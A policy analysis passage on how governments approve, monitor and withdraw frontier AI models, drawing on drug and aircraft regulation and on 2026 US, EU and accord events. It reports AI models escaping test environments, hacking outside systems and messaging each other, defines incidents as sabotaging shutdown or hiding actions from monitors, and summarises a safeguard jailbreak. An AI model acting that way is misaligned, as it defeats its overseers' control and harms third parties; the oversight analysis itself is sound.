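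The FDA gives priority review to drugs that would significantly improve the treatment, diagnosis or prevention of a serious condition. Since 2012 it has also had a breakthrough designation for drugs that early clinical evidence suggests are substantially better than existing treatments. Makers of these drugs get more advice from senior staff during development and can submit their applications in parts. Much of the time saved therefore comes before the formal review. The same could be true for AI if evaluators tested early checkpoints.

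Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the effect of the deadlines in a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline, then compared later safety problems in drugs approved in the last two months before it with those in drugs approved at other times. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, though the 95 per cent confidence interval was very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8.

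The FDA said it could not reproduce the results, and Carpenter then published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports these figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. The outcome measured is either a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

| | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
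|---|---|---|
| Severe safety problems, original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Severe safety problems, revised figures | 15% | 5% |
| Number of drugs, revised figures | 88 | 226 |

Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. The revised percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could change the ratio considerably. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large. A more plausible explanation is that the FDA approves straightforward drugs early and spends longer on doubtful ones. If so, the near-deadline group would have had more problems even without a deadline.

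The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which approvals were close to a deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA's drug centre, said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's revised data, only 28 per cent did.

Carpenter and three other colleagues published a larger analysis in 2012 and again found a link. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis contained clear errors and left out other obvious factors that could explain the pattern. With cleaned data and plausible controls, they found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had a stake in the answer, but the criticism is about data that others can check and deserves to be taken seriously.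 These studies leave the effect of formal deadlines unsettled.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) later examined approvals around informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or a major national holiday, when officials like to finish pending work. The American Economic Association reports that December accounts for 15.07 per cent of US approvals, nearly twice the average for the other months, and that other countries have similar patterns. Drugs approved just before these deadlines had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths, and this was especially true of the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

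Christmas has little to do with how hard a drug is to assess, so this is better evidence that rushing a review itself does harm, though it isn't conclusive because companies partly choose when to apply. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief on the same research, outlines two remedies. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly, or put some of the drugs they approve in busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before the final go-ahead.

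The second remedy would suit AI rather well. During a rush of filings, the authority could approve a model for a small group of users and have a different team recheck it before general release.

Drug review is a weaker guide to how long an AI review should take. A company has usually spent years on clinical trials before it applies, so officials mostly assess completed evidence about a substance that will not change. AI evaluators have to produce much of their evidence during the review. It will also be harder to show statistically whether rushed decisions about AI are worse. Carpenter had data on 314 drugs approved over 13 years, while approved AI models will hopefully cause far too few catastrophes for a similar analysis.

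### Letting the maker do the work

An authority with too few staff can let the developer do part of the review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft. Boeing engineers, in a unit that Boeing manages, check designs and approve many of them on the FAA's behalf. This gives the agency far more expertise than it could afford to hire.

The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this system. Boeing was rushing to compete with Airbus's A320neo and wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new plane without simulator training. It added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. During testing in 2016, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The safety assessment that FAA officials had seen still gave the lower figure, and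 the agency had handed much of the detailed approval work to Boeing's unit.

The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The United States then grounded the plane for 20 months. In 2020 Congress tightened control over delegated work and ended financial rewards for FAA staff who met manufacturers' certification schedules.

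Boeing applied for certification in 2012, and the review took about five years. More time would not have helped officials who were assessing an outdated description. For AI, this is another reason to freeze the model and its safeguards when the developer applies for approval, and to recheck a sample of the developer's own tests.

The comparison with aviation understates some of the difficulties of regulating AI. Aviation has agreed standards for how often a critical part may fail, developed over decades of crash investigations, and the FAA could ground every 737 MAX once it understood the fault. An AI authority would be delegating tests that experts still dispute, although it would have less need to delegate because there are so few frontier laboratories to oversee.

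### Staff and money

CAISI is small for this work. The government has renamed it CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes its work with developers as voluntary. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that account, the UK's AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

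Neither institute offers a good measure of how many full reviews it could do. AISI said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in about two years, or a little over one a month, but many of those tests were narrower than an approval review. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, has announced 2026 assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but its announcements give no total for American models. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain systems.

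The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. If each full review takes 40 staff-weeks and evaluators work 46 weeks a year, an authority needs about 31 evaluators to finish 3 reviews a month, at a cost of about $11 million a year. That is more than CAISI's regular budget, and it doesn't include screening, writing new tests, lawyers or a director.

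| Funding level | Dollars a year | Technical staff, if it paid for nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's regular funding, 2026 | $10 million | 29 |
| Including this year's share of the loan | $15 million | 43 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 57 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 77 |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | 240 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 286 |

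The AI Security and Innovation Act authorizes no more than $20 million because of a House spending ceiling. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized five times as much, although Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft relied on disclosure and licensed auditors instead of approval before release, so the money was not meant to pay for a licensing office. The $84 million estimate covers CAISI's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, not a licensing office. It includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field.

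Officials in the White House and Congress support more funding for CAISI, at least in principle. White House science director Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Hiring evaluators will take time even with enough funding. The Institute for Security and Technology considers expert staff and classified computing a tighter constraint than the cost of running models. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, well below what a leading laboratory pays. OpenAI suggests the flexible hiring rules the government used for its semiconductor program, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that these speed up recruitment without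 closing the pay gap.

Unsettled leadership won't help CAISI meet a deadline either. Its director lasted only days in April, his replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Being closer to the president might bring the centre more money, but it makes it harder to assure companies that politics will not decide whose review finishes first.

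Fees could supply steadier funding. If developers filed 24 models a year, an $84 million budget would come to $3.5 million per model, about 2.5 per cent of the $140 million that the computing for 10^26 operations costs. The FDA charges more, about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 for a new drug application with clinical data. A yearly levy on large developers would be better than a charge per filing, because the authority has to keep spare staff in quiet months for the busy ones. Congress should set the levy and the deadlines, so that companies do not bargain over the length of the reviews they pay for.

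According to the queue formula, a moderate increase in funding could greatly shorten the wait for a review. Suppose CAISI assigned to reviews half of the technical staff that its regular budget could fund. After screening 40 models a year, they could complete about 1.2 full reviews a month, while screening would send them 0.9. Models would wait an average of about two and a half months before a review began. With the $27 million in the president's request, the same share of staff could complete about 3.5 reviews a month. The average wait would fall to about three days, and almost all of the remaining delay would be the testing itself.

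OpenAI proposes making evaluation mandatory only once CAISI has the expertise and capacity to do it. That order makes sense, but without a date or a budget, Congress could postpone the rule indefinitely by never funding the staff. A law could instead take effect on a fixed date, cover only the few models that score highest in screening at first, and lower the cut-offs as the authority hires more staff.

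## Watching, restricting and withdrawing approved models

Most of the people who will probe a model's safeguards get access only after a four-week review has ended. Suppose one way past the safeguards takes an average of 5,000 hours of skilled work to find, and evaluators spend 500 hours looking. If every hour is equally likely to succeed, they have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. After release, a thousand outsiders who each try for an hour a day have a 63 per cent chance of finding it within five days, and are almost certain to find it within a month. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 after researchers found that people could bypass the safeguards.

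An authority that approves models quickly must also be able to revise its decisions quickly. It can attach conditions to an approval, open access in stages, require monitoring and incident reports, restrict some uses and, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

### Conditions and staged release

The authority can approve a model despite a specific doubt by attaching a condition. If the doubt is about biology, for example, the developer could sell the model generally but offer its virology help only to laboratories whose identity it has checked. Conditions work best when an inspector can verify them. A requirement to keep a particular filter running and store the logs for six months is easy to check, whereas people can disagree about what "take appropriate care" requires. A condition can also set a deadline for work that doesn't fit into the review, such as a laboratory study with novices.

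Staged release limits who can use the model at first. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. But two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the largest version in August, so the last stage of the delay achieved little. Staging is more useful for an online service because the developer can withdraw access later.

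Suppose a model does something seriously unsafe in one conversation in 100,000. If 1,000 vetted users each have 20 conversations a day for two weeks, that makes 280,000 conversations and a 94 per cent chance that the failure happens at least once, though somebody still has to notice it. Vetting selects the people least likely to attempt anything criminal, so the first stage is better at revealing accidents than misuse. The authority could correct for this by paying red-teamers to attack the model during the same two weeks. If the danger is cyberattack, the first users should include the companies that maintain important software, so that they have time to patch flaws before attackers get the model.

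### Monitoring and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill of July 2026, would require private evaluators to keep assessing models after release, though only at very large developers. An evaluator who decides, because of "emergent model capabilities" or other new information, that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds would have seven days to report this to the government and the company. The company would then have seven days to describe its corrections, and the evaluator another seven to judge them. The company's formal response would be due 21 days after it received the report, so up to 28 days could pass between the evaluator's conclusion and that response. That is reasonable for a safeguard that is gradually weakening, and imminent dangers fall under the 72-hour rule.

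The Under Secretary for AI Security could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or a substantial modification. This power is valuable because it doesn't depend on the company or its evaluator reporting a problem first.

The usefulness of incident reports depends on how an incident is defined. Anthropic proposes a 15-day limit for reporting, but its definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes a case where this difference matters, in which OpenAI models hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. As far as is known, nobody was hurt, so Anthropic's loss-of-control clause would not have applied, although its separate clause on deceiving the developer might have.

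The same case shows the weakness of any reporting deadline that starts at discovery. The public learned of the incident on 4 September, but OpenAI officials had reportedly known for weeks. With a 15-day limit, the government might have learned of it in August. But most of the delay probably came before anyone at the company noticed the incident, and only a duty to log what agents do and examine the logs would shorten that part.

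The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. If its model is involved in an incident, a company that signs the code agrees to send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The first report can be short. An American law could similarly require a one-page notice within 72 hours and a full account within 15 days. Officials would get early warning, and engineers would not have to guess at causes while they are still containing the problem.

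### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could be limited to certain customers, uses or means of access, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing.

The process has two steps, a provisional order and a final order. A provisional order is based on a preliminary determination, takes effect when the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too pressing. A final order is based on a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding. The Secretary must tell Congress about every order within three days, but has to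 publish only the final ones.

A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If a company applies on day 10, the decision could come on day 40, leaving five days to issue the final order before the provisional one lapses. If the hearing overran and the provisional order lapsed, the Secretary could neither issue a final order, which the bill allows only while a provisional order is in force, nor start again on the same facts. A delayed hearing could therefore let a dangerous model return to the market, much as delay could under deemed approval. Letting a judge extend the provisional order by two weeks would fix this.

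Under the bill, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. A company whose model earns $40 million a day could lose $1.8 billion in 45 days before any judge examined the evidence. Even then, the judge could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The company can apply to have the order lifted, but the Secretary, who imposed it, decides the application and must answer within 14 days.

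If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the bill requires a final order to come with a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary can avoid this duty by never publishing methods, which works against careful decisions. Congress could close the gap by requiring publication by a fixed date.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a second emergency power on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Their bill would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, that is roughly 7 × 10^25 operations.

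The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after a "covered incident", and the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident is covered if a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. It is also covered, even without victims, if a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides an ability or action from a monitor, or pursues a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

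The trigger therefore lets the Secretary act quickly against disobedient systems but only late against misused ones. If evaluators discovered that an obedient model on sale would help anyone make a pathogen, the Secretary could do nothing until an attack had killed 10 people. Even then, the Secretary might be unable to act, because lawyers could dispute whether the "conduct" was the model's or the attacker's.

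The bill might not even cover the incident that prompted it. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the sponsors acted after the breakout by OpenAI's models, which began in an internal evaluation. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but it would be better to settle the point in the bill's text. The revenue test could also exclude models released this year, because a covered company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

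The appeal is faster than under the FRONTIER Act. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a second decision. However, the order has no expiry date.

The idea has support beyond its sponsors. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

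### The European power, and how the three compare

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. The Act requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", which is broader than either American trigger. Except in urgent cases, the provider has at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission makes a request, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with it first.

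| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | European Commission |
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Necessary and appropriate |
| Earliest effect | On delivery of the order | As soon as practicable after the order | After at least 10 working days, unless urgent |
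| Duration | 45 days, then 90 at a time | No limit set | No limit set |
| Court review | After the final order | Straight away | Straight away |
| Largest fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company whose model earns $40 million a day would lose less money by paying either American fine than by obeying the order. The FRONTIER Act makes up for this with up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order. For a company with $50 billion of turnover, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, or about five weeks of that model's sales.

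The FRONTIER Act's trigger suits an approval system best of the three because it allows action before anyone is hurt, although "imminent" needs a clear definition. The SAFE AI Act draft would also allow emergency orders. Hashim and colleagues report that these would be available almost immediately, so officials could halt models more than a year before they had standards for judging them.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

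Since 1992, the FDA has approved some drugs for serious conditions early because they improve an indirect measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit while patients are already taking the drug.

Confirmatory trials often ran late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and in 35 of those cases at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from hurrying a trial that could lead to its withdrawal.

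The FDA took four years to withdraw Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, after a confirmatory trial found no benefit. It had approved the drug in February 2011, and the trial result came in 2019. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the manufacturer contested it, and the FDA issued the final order in April 2023.

In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still undecided. The time to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6, which is still longer than most AI models stay near the frontier.

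The programme also did a lot of good, particularly for people with HIV who could not have waited. Its main defect is that a drug stays on sale until the FDA manages to remove it, so delay benefits the company. Congress partly fixed this in December 2022, when it let the agency require that a confirmatory trial start before approval and gave it a quicker withdrawal procedure.

An AI law could restrict access by default when a required study is late. Suppose an approval depends on a laboratory study with novices, due on day 90. If the authority had no results by day 120, access would automatically shrink to vetted users until the results arrived. Delay would then hurt the developer, which can end it by submitting the study. Because the authority might grant extensions routinely, the law should allow only one and require a published reason.

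### What withdrawal can't undo

An order cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Orders under the FRONTIER Act also cover fine-tuned and compressed versions of a model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. They do not bind a stranger with a copy on a private server, who would be hard to find anyway. Protection therefore has to come before the weights are published, from the separate and stricter approval that publication requires.

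Withdrawing an online service harms customers who did nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the kill switch bill raises concerns about business continuity. A hospital that runs its appointments through a model could lose them overnight. The bill directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and a graduated system that includes slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. An approval law could go further and require each developer to keep its previous approved model ready as a replacement. Someone would first have to test the replacement for the newly found problem, since two models from the same company may well share a weakness.

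Partial orders, which disable only some of a model's abilities, also reduce the damage. If one customer in 200 uses a model for virology, disabling that ability leaves the other 199 with a working product. Partial orders also make officials more willing to act early, because a mistaken restriction would do much less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

An agency may also hesitate to admit that it approved something dangerous. After the first 737 MAX crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Officials had reason to expect a fix soon, but they were also deciding whether a plane their own agency had approved was safe.

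Giving the decision to people who did not approve the model would help. The kill switch bill does this by using another department, but its officials know less about the model. A separate team inside the approving authority would know more, but its reputation would be tied to the authority's. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, which makes a problem harder to ignore. The authority could also record, when it approves a model, which findings would reopen the decision. If the approval assumed that a skilled team needs 100 hours to defeat the safeguards, and an outsider shows how to do it in 10, the file should go to the separate team the same day.

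## Judging the reviews already in operation in the United States and China

Officials in both countries now examine AI models around the time of release. The American review is officially voluntary, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to cut off users' access to two models. China has required a security assessment of public generative AI services since 2023. The assessment mainly checks what the services write and hardly covers the dangers that American proposals are meant to address.

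### The American sequence

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary review | About 8 weeks |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 7 days |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on both | 3 days |
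| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 14 days |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | 4 days |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | 8 days |
| Early August | The administration finishes its review framework but does not publish it | About 4 weeks |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord on safety controls | About 8 weeks |
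| 3 December | The White House announces dates for the accord's audits | 65 days |

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. It considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). These organisations joined Project Glasswing, a program that let them find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

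Newsday (2026) reports that Trump signed the June order less than two weeks after postponing a similar one over fears that it could weaken the country's technological lead. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that lobbying reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

Under the White House text, those 30 days end on the day a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Press accounts usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. If the partners had the model for two weeks before everyone else, officials could first see it 44 days before public release. The order doesn't require officials to reach a decision in that time.

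Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, but section 5 preserves departments' existing authority under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls ten days later without breaching the order, although the result looked much like the licensing that section 3(c) does not authorize.

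### Eighteen days of export controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards were triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. The US government had helped to attack the safeguards before the launch, along with Britain's AISI and private testers, so US officials knew the product before it went on sale.

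The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using either model. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect this information.

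The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

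Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to the models and the Amazon report could check it. If it is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with a model that was still on sale. Officials may have worried that a method that exposed minor flaws would soon expose Fable 5's stronger abilities. That was a good reason to investigate quickly, but a weak reason to leave every user without the model until 1 July.

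To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see what standard the old ones had failed.

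Anthropic also promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It offered a large allocation of computing power and staff to work alongside government testers. By the end of the dispute, the government had secured commitments that the June order had only invited companies to make.

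The department can act quickly because it doesn't need to issue a public rule. HSF Kramer compares the directive to "is informed" letters, in which the department notifies one exporter that a particular product now needs a licence. The firm says officials had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. American export law also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company that sues generally has to argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, sued the government because its Canadian teams had lost access.

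Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four measures:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily others could find or copy it.

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. Publishing such a scale beforehand would at least have given the two sides something specific to argue about. The government would still have to choose the score at which it acts, because the companies drafting the scale sell the models that would be scored.

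### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the change as "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days later, the administration gave the company "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. The government had not ordered the delay, but OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the directive to Anthropic and could guess that refusing might bring a similar directive.

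The June order required officials to finish the review framework by 1 August. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that the White House went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already noted that such a scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money.

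In September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories from the left, such as Public Citizen, and from the right, such as Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accept that some parts may need to stay secret but want to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. This seems right, since a start-up can't prepare for a test it has never seen, and its bigger rivals have discussed that test with the White House.

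GPT-6 Astra was the first major OpenAI release after the framework. The company began a phased rollout on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Two days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that the model had reached the company's own Critical level for cyberattack, so it had reason to widen access slowly whether or not officials asked it to.

### The September accord

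Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
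2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

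The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The administration announced deadlines at a meeting with the companies on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also describes hiring auditors as something the companies agreed to do without a statute requiring it.

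Under the accord, companies should monitor risks that include biological and chemical threats, while the June order's threshold covers only hacking. But the auditors will assess a company's controls, as they will under the Illinois law, and the accord gives neither them nor the government the power to stop a release. Companies have 93 days from signing to hire the auditors, about as long as some developers take to produce a new model.

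### How officials reviewed the November releases

Two major models came out in that interval. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November, 52 days before the auditor deadline. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in ChatGPT Work, its Codex coding tool and its developer interface.

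It is unclear whether the US government reviewed either model beforehand, or what it found if it did. Britain's AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and METR examined an early snapshot in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the company's evaluations of biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities, including tests for its Critical level in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's June promise of early access would probably have applied to Mythos 5.2, so officials may well have had it for weeks. Both launches went ahead without a limited public preview like GPT-5.6's. This could mean that officials had tested the models and were satisfied, that they had lost interest, or that neither model counted as a covered frontier model. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials reviewed the models thoroughly or at all.

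### The American process under six tests

| Test | June order and August framework | Export controls on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | Classified, but a developer can ask about its model | None published |
| Published standard | No | No |
| Fixed deadline | Up to 30 days of access, with no decision due | None; the controls lasted 18 days |
| Reasons given | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | The directive gave no specific details |
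| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | Negotiation, or a difficult lawsuit |
| Equal treatment | Unknown | Doubtful |

The 30-day window comes closest to passing, since a company can at least plan around it. The lack of a standard does the most harm, because a company cannot tell what to repair and a judge has little to compare the decision with. Anthropic could fix the Amazon technique after seeing a demonstration, but it could not know whether the fix was enough until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls.

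Anthropic got an order with 90 minutes' notice and lost all its users, while OpenAI got a request and kept a preview running. This difference is partly defensible because Fable 5 was already on sale, whereas officials could talk to OpenAI before its launch. The treatment of weaker models that could reproduce the Amazon results is harder to defend, because those models were on sale too.

Five Democratic senators asked the administration about most of these gaps on 3 August, in a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates unacceptable risk, and how a company could offer technical evidence or request reconsideration. They also asked what legal authority officials relied on when they required changes to a model, particularly if the officials had mentioned export controls as the alternative. Such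 an informal demand may leave no written decision to appeal.

### The charge of licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that the president has acquired the equivalent of a licensing regime without explicit authority from Congress. It says his administration sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when companies may release models to the public. The administration's own language supports part of this. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

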